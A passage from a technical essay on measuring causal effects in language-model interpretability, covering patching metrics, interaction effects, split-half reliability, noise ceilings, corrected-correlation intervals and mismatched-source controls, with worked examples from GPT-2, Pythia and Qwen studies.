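A correct edit can appear to have no effect when measured with the wrong metric. GPT-2 small got 0.0% of Huang's arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On a copying task it scored 99.5%, so accuracy could fall, but it would not change if an ablation made the model less confident without changing its top answer. The log-probability of the right word still showed clear effects on this task. Ablating the five most important heads one at a time lowered it by an average of 0.412 on new copying examples, which corresponds to a probability about a third lower, compared with an average of 0.029 for random heads.

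Log-probability also levels off because it cannot exceed 0. With two possible answers, increasing the right one's lead from 6 to 8 logits raises its log-probability only from −0.0025 to −0.0003. Comparing a flat log-probability result with the logit difference will reveal this.

Some researchers clip normalised recovery to the range from zero to one, which hides overshoot and turns noise into a positive average. If the true recovery is zero and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the clipped values average 0.08. Normalised recovery is also unstable for pairs with a small logit gap, and a few such pairs can hide a trend that is clear in the raw logits.

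### What a single patch measures

Self-repair is one example of a wider problem, which is that a component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, separate the two using four runs: the clean prompt, the corrupted prompt, the corrupted prompt with the component's clean activation, and the clean prompt with its corrupted activation. Call the four outcomes Y(clean), Y(corrupted), Y(restored) and Y(removed). Then

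pure effect = Y(restored) − Y(corrupted)

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(restored) − Y(removed) + Y(corrupted)

Y(clean) − Y(removed) = pure effect + interaction

The last line is the drop researchers usually measure when they patch a corrupted activation into a clean run. It contains the component's own contribution plus its interaction with everything that bypasses it.

Suppose a toy network outputs 4 if either of two components is active and 0 otherwise. Restoring one component in the corrupted run raises the output by 4, but removing it from the clean run changes nothing, so the pure effect is 4 and the interaction is −4. If the network instead outputs 4 only when both components are active, restoring one changes nothing and removing one lowers the output by 4, so the pure effect is 0 and the interaction is 4.

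Real heads come close to both extremes. In GPT-2 small, one of the three name-writing heads had a pure effect of 2.575 logits and an interaction of −2.281. Removing it lowered the margin by only 0.294, and it fell from first to twelfth in the ranking. Heads that detect the repeated name had pure effects near zero and positive interactions, so a researcher who only restored activations would have missed most of them.

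Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction vanishes if the rest of the network responds linearly over the range of the four runs. Otherwise, the interaction can be larger when the clean and corrupted activations are further apart. In a task where the prompts differed by one word, the two ways of patching ranked heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996), but with less similar prompts the correlation fell as low as 0.10. Choosing more similar prompts can therefore reduce interactions, but it also hides heads that contribute mostly through interaction.

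Groups of components also interact in ways that single-head effects would not have predicted. Removing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the margin by 4.75 logits, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the margin by 1.44 logits while the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 after the circuit was removed.

### The case of *Lagged Coupling*

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested whether a direction that reveals what a model represents can also steer the model. The study used four kinds of task and six Pythia language models, each at eight points in training. At each point, Xun trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the answer from an activation. Xun then added a vector of length one along the probe's direction at a single site and measured the change in the correct token's lead over the highest-scoring alternative. As controls,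 Xun added random vectors of the same length at the same site.

The probes worked almost perfectly from step 1,000 onwards in every model. The models' own outputs improved much later. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the score for separating right from wrong answers by their logits rose from 0.52, about chance, to 0.91 at the end of training. Steering had almost no effect. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and training step, its effect lay within two standard deviations of the random controls. Four of the five exceptions were negative effects in the first 2,000 steps. The fifth, a positive effect in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000.

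Xun defines the noise floor as the median absolute effect of the random vectors, and "headroom" as the typical size of the activation's component along the probe direction:

| Parameters | Noise floor (logits) | Growth of headroom in training |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.00398 | 2.0× |
| 410 million | 0.00597 | 8.1× |
| 1 billion | 0.00619 | 3.0× |
| 2.8 billion | 0.01179 | 46.9× |
| 6.9 billion | 0.0286 | 37.7× |
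| 12 billion | 0.0328 | 56.8× |

No steering effect exceeded 0.016 logits. That is about half the noise floor in the two largest models but above the floor at 2.8 billion parameters, contrary to the paper's description. Xun also varied the steering strength and found flat curves wherever the effect was null. Xun concludes that the edit was not too weak, and that the models increasingly represent the answer along this direction even though it has little influence on their outputs. If so, a probe that is good for monitoring a model in safety work could still be useless for controlling it.

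A stronger intervention might have worked. Xun argues otherwise because the probe direction is the most direct route, the dose-response curves are flat and random edits of equal length do no better. But the curves and the random edits would also be flat if every strength tried fell within an activation plateau, and the paper doesn't list the strengths. In GPT-2 small, rotating an activation by 40 degrees takes a sideways push of 0.84 times its length, and two activations in the layer that Heimersheim and Mendel edited are typically about 50 units apart, so a push of length one is tiny if late Pythia activations are on a similar scale.

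The push also became weaker relative to the activations during training. In the largest model, headroom grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so the same push went from 26 times the typical component along the probe direction to less than half that component. Xun divides the effect by headroom and reports that the result stays below 0.11%, but dividing a near-zero effect by a growing number would give small values anyway. At the last step, the ratio of 0.108% corresponds to an effect of 0.0023 logits (0.108% of 2.16), which is one fourteenth of the noise floor.

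An effect that small would hardly matter in practice, so the size of the intervention is a bigger concern than the noise floor. The study shows that moving the activation a distance of one along the direction at one site has almost no effect. Testing whether the direction has a causal role would require larger changes, scaled to the length of the activation, and edits at several sites.

### Telling a plateau from a measurement floor

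Increasing the dose can't by itself show whether an effect was damped or hidden by noise, because either kind may appear once the edit is strong enough. Suppose a researcher tests 100 prompts, and effects vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 logit. She finds an effect of 0.8 logits at a dose of 8 and no clear effect at a dose of 1. If the response is proportional to the dose, the effect at a dose of 1 should be 0.1 logits, well below the 0.28 she can reliably detect with 100 prompts.

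With 1,600 prompts, the standard error falls from 0.1 to 0.025. An estimate near 0.1 at the low dose would mean the response was proportional and the first sample was too small to show it. An estimate of 0.00, with a 95% interval of about ±0.05, would point to a real plateau, provided she used signed effects.

She also needs a second outcome measure, because a saturated one would give the same tight interval around zero. If accuracy stays flat while the logit difference moves, the flat result came from using accuracy as the metric. If the logit difference is also flat but a late layer shifts consistently in one direction, the edit changed something that the chosen logits don't reflect. If everything stays flat even at doses as large as the natural difference between prompts, more data is unlikely to help. She should then try a wider edit or remove possible backups at the same time.

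## How reliable are effect estimates, and what ceiling does that set?

Researchers often want to know why an intervention affects some components more than others, so they correlate the measured effects with another property of the components. A weak correlation is evidence of a weak relationship only if the effects are measured reliably enough to detect a strong one.

In classical test theory, a measured effect is the true effect plus an independent error. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the standard definition:

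reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

The true variance is the variance of the true effects from one component to the next.

### Splitting the data in half

Nobody can observe the true effects, but measuring every component twice gets around this. When the errors of the two measurements are unrelated, only the true effects contribute to their covariance, so the correlation between the measurements estimates the reliability. The split-half procedure obtains both measurements from one dataset:

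1. Divide the prompts at random into halves A and B.
2. Compute each component's mean effect in A, and separately in B.
3. Correlate the two lists of means across components.
4. Repeat with other random splits and average the correlations.
5. Correct the result for the fact that each half has only half the data.

The last step uses the Spearman–Brown formula. Let T be the true variance and E the error variance of a mean over all the prompts. A mean over half as many prompts has twice the error variance, so the two halves correlate at r = T / (T + 2E). The reliability of the full data is T / (T + E), and a little algebra shows that this equals

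full-data reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

A split-half correlation of 0.6 implies a reliability of 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75 for the full data. For a dataset n times the size of one half, the reliability is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the split-half correlation. Researchers can use this formula to plan how many prompts they need.

The two halves must not share any noise. Suppose the effect on a question is the accuracy of sampled answers with the intervention minus the accuracy without it. If both halves used the same runs without the intervention, chance variation in those runs would shift both estimates the same way and make the effects look more repeatable than they are. *The Illusion of Robustness* therefore splits both the runs with irrelevant context and the runs without it, and averages over 200 random splits.

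### From reliability to a ceiling

Independent errors in two variables don't change their expected covariance, but they do increase both standard deviations. Since a correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, noise pulls it towards zero:

observed r = true r × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

This is the attenuation formula. The square-root term in it is the noise ceiling, and dividing an observed correlation by that ceiling estimates the true correlation. If one variable has no measurement error, its reliability is 1, and the ceiling depends only on the other variable's reliability.

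Suppose the split-half correlation over the 132 country pairs is 0.6, so the full-data reliability is 0.75 and the ceiling is √0.75 = 0.87. The source country's frequency in the training data, which the researcher can count exactly, correlates with the effects at 0.52. She then estimates the true correlation as 0.52 / 0.87 = 0.60.

Charles Spearman split an observed score into a true score and an error in a 1904 paper, where he also introduced the correction for unreliability (Revelle, 2014, *Charles Spearman*). Spearman and William Brown both published the formula for combining halves in 1910, though *Typology of Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability* traces it to Brown's earlier unpublished thesis.

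Neuroscientists needed a ceiling because a neuron responds differently each time an animal sees or hears the same stimulus. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, point out that a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and recorded responses could come from an excellent model of noisy data or a poor model of clean data. To account for this, Hsu and colleagues had earlier divided the correlation by its upper bound, which they estimated from the similarity between two halves of the trials. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, describe a similar procedure for brain scans. They set the ceiling to zero when the two halves correlate negatively, because the formula gives no sensible value in that case.

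Comparing people with artificial networks involves noise on both sides. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares human ratings of how authentic images look with the predictions of neural networks. It estimates the reliability of the ratings by repeatedly splitting the raters into groups of 12 and 13. For the networks, it trains ten versions of each architecture and averages the correlations over all 45 pairs of versions. The ceiling is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. It is easy to take the square root twice by mistake. With a human reliability of 0.64 and a network reliability of 1, the ceiling is 0.80, but entering the human ceiling of 0.80 in place of the human reliability gives 0.89.

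### Reliable and unreliable attention heads

*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* shows how much reliability can differ between two measurements of the same components. An attention head's output at a token is a weighted sum of the value vectors of that token and all earlier ones. The intervention removes the part of this output that lies along the token's own value vector. Other researchers had proposed building transformers without this part, arguing that it might be redundant.

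For every head, the paper measured a structural statistic, the cosine between the head's output and the token's own value vector, which is 1 when they point the same way. It also measured the intervention's effect on the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. If the structural statistic identified heads where the removal matters, it should correlate with the effect on loss.

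Each half of the data contained 64 documents, each cut to 128 tokens. The split-half correlation of the structural statistic was above 0.99 in all three models of the main study. For the effect on the loss, it was 0.795 in GPT-2, 0.419 in Pythia-160M and 0.531 in Pythia-410M. The documents were therefore enough to measure a head's geometry with almost perfect reliability, but they gave only a rough estimate of how editing the head changed the loss.

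The paper calls an effect reliable if this correlation is at least 0.6 and attenuated if it is between 0.3 and 0.6. Below 0.3, it calls the effect unresolvable and draws no conclusion from a weak correlation. GPT-2 counts as reliable under this rule and both Pythia models as attenuated. However, these cut-offs apply to half of the data, and correspond to full-data reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.46 after the Spearman–Brown correction. If the 0.6 cut-off were applied to the full data instead, Pythia-410M would pass with a reliability of 0.69 and Pythia-160M would just miss it with 0.59.

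In Pythia-160M, the structural statistic and the effect had a raw correlation of 0.149. The paper divides this by a ceiling of √(0.419 × 0.994) = 0.645, computed from half-sample reliabilities, to get a corrected correlation of 0.231. This overcorrects, because the raw correlation uses averages over both halves, which have less noise than either half alone. Adjusting the reliabilities to the full sample with Spearman–Brown gives 0.591 and 0.997, which raises the ceiling to √(0.591 × 0.997) = 0.77 and lowers the corrected correlation to 0.149 / 0.77 = 0.19.

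The paper acknowledges this mismatch and describes its adjusted values as a diagnostic, not as estimates of the true correlations. The table below adds the Spearman–Brown version for all three models. "Excess" is a second structural statistic that subtracts the head's average cosine with the value vectors of earlier tokens.

| Model | Structural statistic | Raw correlation | Adjusted in the paper | Adjusted with Spearman–Brown |
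|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | cosine | 0.462 | 0.519 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2 | excess | 0.279 | 0.313 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-160M | cosine | 0.149 | 0.231 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-160M | excess | 0.189 | 0.292 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-410M | cosine | −0.025 | −0.034 | −0.03 |
| Pythia-410M | excess | 0.249 | 0.342 | 0.30 |

The over-correction is worst where the effects are noisiest, but it doesn't change the overall finding that the cosine predicts the effect moderately well in GPT-2 and is useless in Pythia-410M. Another way to avoid the mismatch is to correlate the structural statistic from half A with the effect from half B, repeat with the halves swapped, and divide the average correlation by the half-sample ceiling. The numerator and denominator are then based on the same amount of data.

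All of these are rank correlations, which compare the order of the heads instead of their values. The attenuation formula is exact only for ordinary (Pearson) correlations, but the difference is tiny when values are normally distributed. At a Pearson reliability of 0.64, for example, the true ceiling for a rank correlation is 0.786, and the formula applied to rank-based reliabilities gives 0.789. The approximation can be worse when a few heads have large effects and most have effects near zero, because noise then changes most of the ranks but hardly changes the few large values. A simulation is safer in such cases. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues describe one for brain scans that draws artificial true responses, adds noise of the estimated size and correlates the noisy responses with the true ones. Researchers could do the same with effects and rank correlations, provided the artificial effects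 have a realistic distribution.

### How many documents are enough?

The general Spearman–Brown formula can be solved for the amount of data. To get from a reliability r to a target R, one needs

n = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

times as much data. For Pythia-160M, going from 0.419 to 0.8 takes 0.8 × 0.581 / (0.419 × 0.2) = 5.5 times the 64 documents in one half, or about 355 documents. The study had 128 in total. Pythia-410M would need about 226, and GPT-2 only 66. A reliability of 0.9 in Pythia-160M would take about 800 documents, so the last few points are expensive. The calculation assumes that the extra documents resemble the old ones and that 0.419 is itself accurate.

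The formula also makes results from different amounts of data comparable. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* later tested two larger models with 32 documents per half and found split-half correlations of 0.67 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.63 in Pythia-2.8B. With 64 documents per half, these should rise to about 0.80 and 0.77, compared with 0.42 and 0.53 in the two smaller Pythia models. The paper claims no trend with model size, because the numbers of documents differed and the correlation did not rise with every increase in size. Adjusting for the number of documents widens the gap between the two smaller and the two larger models, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

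Pythia-2.8B also gives the clearest negative result in the paper. The cosine correlated with the effect at 0.003 over 1,024 heads. The full-data ceiling is about 0.87, so noise would have weakened a real correlation only slightly. If the heads were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly ±0.06 before correcting for noise and ±0.07 after. Heads in the same layer are probably not independent, which would make the interval somewhat wider, but a strong correlation is still very unlikely.

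### Ruling out noise as an explanation

*The Illusion of Robustness* used a ceiling for a similar purpose. It intervened on the prompt rather than on an activation, but the analysis would be the same. It tested eight language models on benchmark questions with and without a long stretch of made-up words in front, and measured how much the accuracy on each question changed. Some questions became harder and others easier. If certain questions were inherently fragile, accuracy on them should change in the same direction in several models.

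On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.02. But with only 20 answers per question in each condition, sampling noise could have hidden a real correlation.

The split-half correlations within each model ranged from 0.60 to 0.87 on this benchmark. After the Spearman–Brown correction, every model's reliability was at least 0.75, so the ceiling on the correlation between any two models was at least 0.75. A true correlation of 0.30 would therefore appear as 0.22 or more, far outside the interval. Dividing the interval's upper end by the lowest ceiling gives about 0.03, which suggests the average true correlation is no higher than that.

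The paper overstates the reliabilities on its other three benchmarks by calling them comparable. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, two of the models had split-half correlations of only 0.22 and 0.32, which imply full-data reliabilities of 0.36 and 0.48 and a ceiling of 0.42. A true correlation of 0.30 between these two models would appear as 0.13, which could easily go undetected with 190 questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the lowest ceiling is about 0.59. The average correlation there was again 0.00, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.01, so the conclusion holds for that benchmark too.

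The method can also find correlations when they exist. In one of the models, gpt-5.4, the study compared made-up words with other kinds of irrelevant context, such as random web pages. On MMLU-Pro, the changes from different kinds of context had an average pairwise correlation of 0.37. Some of that correlation could be shared noise if the comparisons reused the same no-context answers.

Shared noise had a large effect elsewhere in the study. The researchers tested whether accuracy changes more on questions where gpt-5.4 is uncertain. They compared the squared change in accuracy with uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy without context. Both quantities depend on p, so when they are calculated from the same no-context answers, chance variation in those answers affects both. On a log-odds scale, the rank correlation was 0.66 when the quantities came from the same answers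 and 0.21 when they came from separate ones.

Using separate answers leaves less data for each estimate, which also lowers the correlation. The paper estimates the ceiling for the separate estimates at about 0.43. Dividing 0.21 by this gives 0.49, still well below 0.66, so the extra noise can't explain the whole drop. The attenuation formula covers only independent errors, which pull a correlation towards zero. Shared errors between two variables can raise the correlation, and no reliability correction will remove them.

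### Reliability depends on which components are in the study

An effect can be large and easy to replicate but still have low reliability. Psychologists call this the reliability paradox, after *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017). In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word and slow down when the word names a different colour. Nearly everyone slows down, so a small study can detect the effect. But because people differ little in how much they slow down, their ranking may change from one session to the next. Hedge and colleagues asked people to repeat several such tasks after three weeks and found reliabilities from about 0.2 to 0.7.

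Krajcsi explains that differences between people make it harder to show that the average effect isn't zero, but raise reliability by increasing the true variance. An intervention that shifts every target by exactly the same amount therefore has a reliability of zero.

The choice of components affects the reliability even if the noise stays the same. Suppose the true effects of a model's 144 heads have a standard deviation of 0.05 logits and the errors do too, for a reliability of 0.5. If a researcher then restricts the analysis to one layer, where the true effects have a standard deviation of only 0.02 logits, the reliability drops to 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.0025) = 0.14, even though the measurements are just as precise. Researchers therefore can't use the reliability across all heads to justify a correlation within one layer. Reporting the error's standard deviation in logits alongside the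 reliability makes such cases easier to recognise.

Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) argue in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* that a task's reliability is defined only for a given number of trials. They also distinguish two problems that researchers tend to confuse: too few people make a correlation imprecise, while too few trials per person bias it towards zero. In experiments on activations, components correspond to people and prompts to trials. Adding attention heads while keeping the same few prompts therefore narrows the interval around a correlation that is still biased towards zero.

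### Corrected correlations need their own intervals

Dividing by a small and uncertain ceiling can produce impossible results, such as correlations above 1. Rouder and colleagues simulated pairs of tasks with a true correlation of 0.80 and realistic noise. The corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% exceeded 1. Such values usually occur because the sample happened to overestimate the correlation or underestimate the reliability, though shared noise can also cause them. Cutting them back to 1 hides how uncertain they are.

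A common interval for corrected correlations, the Hunter–Schmidt interval, treats the reliabilities as known exactly. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, derives one that includes their uncertainty. Let ρ be the observed correlation, r₁ and r₂ the reliabilities, and s the standard error of each. The squared standard error of the corrected correlation is

s(ρ)² / (r₁r₂) + ¼ · ρ² / (r₁r₂) · (s(r₁)² / r₁² + s(r₂)² / r₂²)

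The first term is the uncertainty in the observed correlation, magnified by the correction. The second term comes from the reliabilities and grows with the observed correlation. One of Moss's examples has 100 people, an observed correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.5. The older interval runs from 0.95 to 1, and the new one runs from 0.84 to 1.

When the observed correlation is small, the second term hardly matters. For the cosine in Pythia-160M, treating the 144 heads as independent gives a standard error of about 0.08 for the raw correlation and 0.07 for the reliability of the effect. The first term alone then gives a standard error of 0.107 for the corrected correlation. The corrected estimate of 0.19 has a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.40, and the raw interval, from about −0.01 to 0.30, also includes zero. Correcting for attenuation enlarges the estimate and its error together,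 so it can't make a weak result significant.

Moss's formula relies on scores being approximately normal and on the correlation and reliabilities being estimated independently. Researchers usually have the raw data when they measure activations, so they can instead bootstrap the whole calculation, recomputing the correlation, both reliabilities and the corrected value in every resample. Moss notes that such bootstrap intervals have performed well in earlier studies.

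### A repeatable artefact is still an artefact

High reliability only means that a measurement gives similar results on different data. Code that edits the wrong part of an attention block, like the faulty ablation Huang found, can do so on every document, so its effects may be very repeatable. A reliable measurement can also reflect something other than what its name suggests.

*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* measures the cosine between an attention head's output and the token's own value vector. The cosine's reliability was above 0.99 in the main study, but about half of the cosine was not specific to that vector. A head's output also points partly along the value vectors of randomly chosen earlier tokens, and this background accounted for 48% to 63% of the cosine in nine models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The background depends on the length of the text. In GPT-2,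 the share specific to the token's own value vector was 24% with 64 tokens and 41% with 1,024, so the percentages are only comparable between studies that use the same length.

The paper then tested whether removing the token's own value direction helps a model during training, or whether removing any direction would also help. It trained small 50.9-million-parameter transformers from scratch in three versions: an unmodified one, one that could remove the part of each head's output along the token's own value vector, and one that could remove the part along a fixed random direction. In the two modified versions, each head learned how much to remove. For each of eight random seeds, all three versions started from the same weights and saw the same 400 million tokens, so differences between seeds largely cancelled out in comparisons between versions.

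Removing the own-value direction lowered the loss by 0.0029 nats per token compared with the unmodified model (p = 0.0023). Removing the random direction raised it by 0.0011 (95% interval −0.0003 to 0.0024), which is compatible with no effect. Compared directly, the loss was 0.0040 nats lower with the own-value direction removed than with the random direction removed (p = 0.0018). This comparison matters most because a significant result for one intervention and a non-significant result for the other don't by themselves show that the two differ.

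The paper acknowledges weaknesses in the control. The random direction was the same for every token, whereas the own-value direction changes from token to token. The benefit could therefore come from removing a direction that varies with the text, whether or not it is the token's own. Removing an earlier token's value vector would be a better control, since that direction also changes with every token. The amount removed also differed between the versions, and in later layers the models with a random direction had on average learned to add to it instead of removing it. The study used eight seeds instead of the planned twelve and tested only one small model size.

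## Is the effect specific to the content that was changed?

An effect can be repeatable and well above the noise floor, yet have little to do with the content that the researcher copied in. Patching France's activation into the Japan prompt moved the logit difference by 4.5 towards Paris, but some of that shift may be damage to the Tokyo logit. To find out how much, the researcher can patch in Peru's activation and again measure Paris against Tokyo. If this gives an effect of 2.5 logits, only 2.0 of the 4.5 depend on the source being France.

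### What each control rules out

Peru is a mismatched source in this example. It is one of four common controls, and each rules out a different explanation:

| Control | Explanation it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random components | Editing any components of this kind has the same effect | The chosen components may matter equally for every input |
| Random directions of equal norm | Any push of this size has the same effect | Other meaningful directions may work too |
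| Mismatched source | Overwriting these components has the same effect whatever the content | The two sources may also differ in format or topic |
| Inputs or properties that should stay unchanged | The edit changes everything | The edit may change something nobody measured |

Random directions are often a weak baseline. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) edited the activation for a word such as "Paris" by subtracting a "part of France" direction and adding a "part of Germany" one. The edit succeeded if the model then rated Germany above France. In Llama 3.1 8B, such edits succeeded in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the result. But a random edit will rarely lift one particular country above another. A harder test would add Brazil's direction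 instead of Germany's and check whether Germany still overtakes France, since subtracting France's direction might be enough to cause that.

Sakata and colleagues also looked at predictions that should not change. An edit that moves Paris to Germany, for instance, should leave it in Europe. Their edits only partly preserved these predictions, and success varied across models and subject areas.

Even patches of the same total length can differ in strength. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of building a patch from the same learned feature directions. The reference patch made a Llama model switch to the source prompt's answer on 175 of 304 inputs. The alternative patch, scaled to the same total length, failed to produce 11 of these switches and produced one on another input. When they instead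 scaled it to shift the model's whole output distribution as much as the reference did, it reproduced all 175.

A researcher who uses a mismatched source has to decide what should differ. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses source prompts that follow the same rule and have the same number of examples, but contain different tokens. Any effect that remains with these prompts must come from something the prompts share, which could be the rule itself. The paper attributes an effect to its circuit only if the matched source produces a larger effect than both this control and random heads outside the circuit.

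### Twelve neurons with the same value on every question

Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, and the model then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines what such a result can show, using groups of 12 neurons in smaller models. Each group has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough that Yavuz could test them all.

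In Study 1, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two options, A and B. The outcome was the margin, meaning the right letter's logit minus the wrong letter's. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons by how much zeroing them lowered the margin, then ran the usual checks:

- Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers changed it by about 0%.
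- The effects of single neurons added up almost perfectly, explaining 99% of the variation between subsets.
- On rephrased questions, the ranking of the subsets was almost the same, with correlations of 0.96 to 1.00.
- On ten new questions, zeroing the same neurons lowered the margin by 24%.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, and the margin changed by at most about 1%. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question. Their typical magnitude was 2.53, but a neuron's value typically differed from its average on the other questions by only 0.12. Zeroing had removed a nearly constant signal that the model used for all the questions.

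The null result from swapping values is weak evidence by itself. A swap moves a neuron only about 5% as far as zeroing does, so if the response were proportional, the margin would fall by about 0.27 × 0.05 = 1%, which is hard to detect. Stronger evidence is that the neurons' values barely differ between a question about France and one about Sweden. The neurons could carry information about the country only if later layers were very sensitive to these small differences, and the swap showed no sign of that.

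The random control could not have revealed any of this, because it showed only that the 12 neurons mattered more than others in the same layers, which is also true of neurons that carry a constant signal.

### Scar, Simba and the wrong film

Study 2 used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, whom Yavuz calls the bridge, and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 of these chains and, for each model, kept those where it got both steps and the full question right with a margin of at least 1 logit. The margin was now the answer's logit minus the bridge's. This left 11 chains each for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and 10 for Gemma-3-1B.

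For each chain, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their values from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The model then preferred the bridge to the answer in 10 of 11, 10 of 11 and 8 of 10 chains. Patching 12 random neurons the same way never reversed an answer.

Yavuz also patched the selected neurons with values from the full question of a different chain, which has nothing to do with Simba. This lowered the margin too. The effects below are fractions of the clean margin, so an effect above 1 means that the model prefers the bridge:

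| Model | Matched source | Mismatched source | Difference | Mismatched as a share of matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.52 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.89 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 49% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.82 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 47% |

About half of the matched effect therefore appears even when the source is about something else. If the clean margin in Qwen3-1.7B is 4 logits, the matched patch lowers it by 6.1 logits and the mismatched patch by 3.4, so only 2.7 logits of the drop depend on using the matched source.

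This difference is the quantity to report when the claim is about content. A matched patch does two things. It erases what the neurons held before, and it writes in the bridge. A mismatched patch on the same neurons and the same target also erases the old values, but writes in something irrelevant. If the damage from erasing is about equal, then

matched effect = erasure + content

mismatched effect = erasure

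matched − mismatched = content

Subtracting within each target also removes the target part b(t) from the five-part equation, since a fragile prompt is fragile under both patches. The source part a(s) cancels on average if every source is the matched source for one target and a mismatched source for the others.

With only a random control, a researcher would subtract roughly zero and attribute the full 1.52 to the bridge, which is more than twice the estimated content effect in Qwen3-1.7B. She also could not distinguish these neurons from a group that has an effect of 0.9 under every source and therefore no content effect.

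The differences in the table are rough estimates because each is one median minus another, whereas a careful analysis would subtract within each chain first. The mismatched effects are also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 1.40 in Qwen3-1.7B. All three intervals extend above 1, so a mismatched source reversed the preference in at least some cases.

The matched source was also a first-step question, while the mismatched source was a full two-step question, so some of the difference could come from the type of question instead of the bridge. The first-step question of another chain, such as "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?", would be a better control. Measuring the bridge's and the answer's logits separately would also help. The matched patch raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the answer's by 3.7, and there is no obvious reason why an unrelated source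 would raise the logit for "Simba".

Yavuz ran another test in which the neurons selected for one chain received values from a second chain's first-step question, while the model answered that second chain's full question. The effects were only 0.18, 0.09 and 0.11 of the clean margin, though the intervals don't account for many pairs sharing a chain. So the neurons are specific to their own chain. But this test can't replace one with a mismatched source, because neurons that matter for the *Lion King* question may not matter for the Eiffel Tower question, whatever values they receive.

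Smaller subsets of a 12-neuron group can also reverse the preference, and often more than one subset can. On the *Lion King* chain, the smallest subset that reversed it had 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group reversed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it.

### Testing the difference directly

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), patching an activation from a correct answer into a hallucinating run of the same prompt corrected 8 of 24 answers. Patching in an activation from a correct answer to a different prompt corrected 6 of 48, and resampling without any patch corrected 5 of 48. The paper concludes that the effect is specific to the prompt, but the evidence is suggestive at best, because the 21-percentage-point difference between the two kinds of patch had a p-value of 0.056.

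Using more mismatched sources allows the comparison to reach a smaller p-value. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), which studies prompts that override a word's usual meaning, ran 50 patches per model from other items chosen at random. In every model, the patch from the same item had a larger effect than all 50. By the 1/(k + 1) rule for random controls, this gives a p-value of about 0.02 for each model.

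### Completeness and selectivity

In causal probing, researchers edit one property of an activation and see whether the model's prediction changes. For example, they might edit whether the activation represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural, and see whether the model predicts a different verb form. If the edit changes the property only partly, the model may seem not to use that property. If the edit also changes other properties, one of those may cause the effect. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) call an edit complete if it fully changes the intended property and selective if it leaves other properties unchanged.

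Trained probes measure both. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, compare the probes' outputs using the total variation distance, TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions:

completeness = 1 − TV(after, intended)

selectivity = 1 − TV(after, before) / largest possible TV

The intended distribution gives the new value a probability of 1, so completeness is the probability the probe assigns to that value after the edit. Selectivity uses a probe for a property that should not change, such as the grammatical number of another noun between the subject and the verb. If that probe's probabilities go from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the distance is 0.2. The distance would be largest, at 0.9, if all the probability moved to the least likely value, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78.

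Canby and colleagues found a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity in every method they tested. Khorasani and colleagues report these scores for subject–verb agreement in natural sentences:

| Method | Llama-3-8B: completeness | Llama-3-8B: selectivity | Pythia-70M: completeness | Pythia-70M: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
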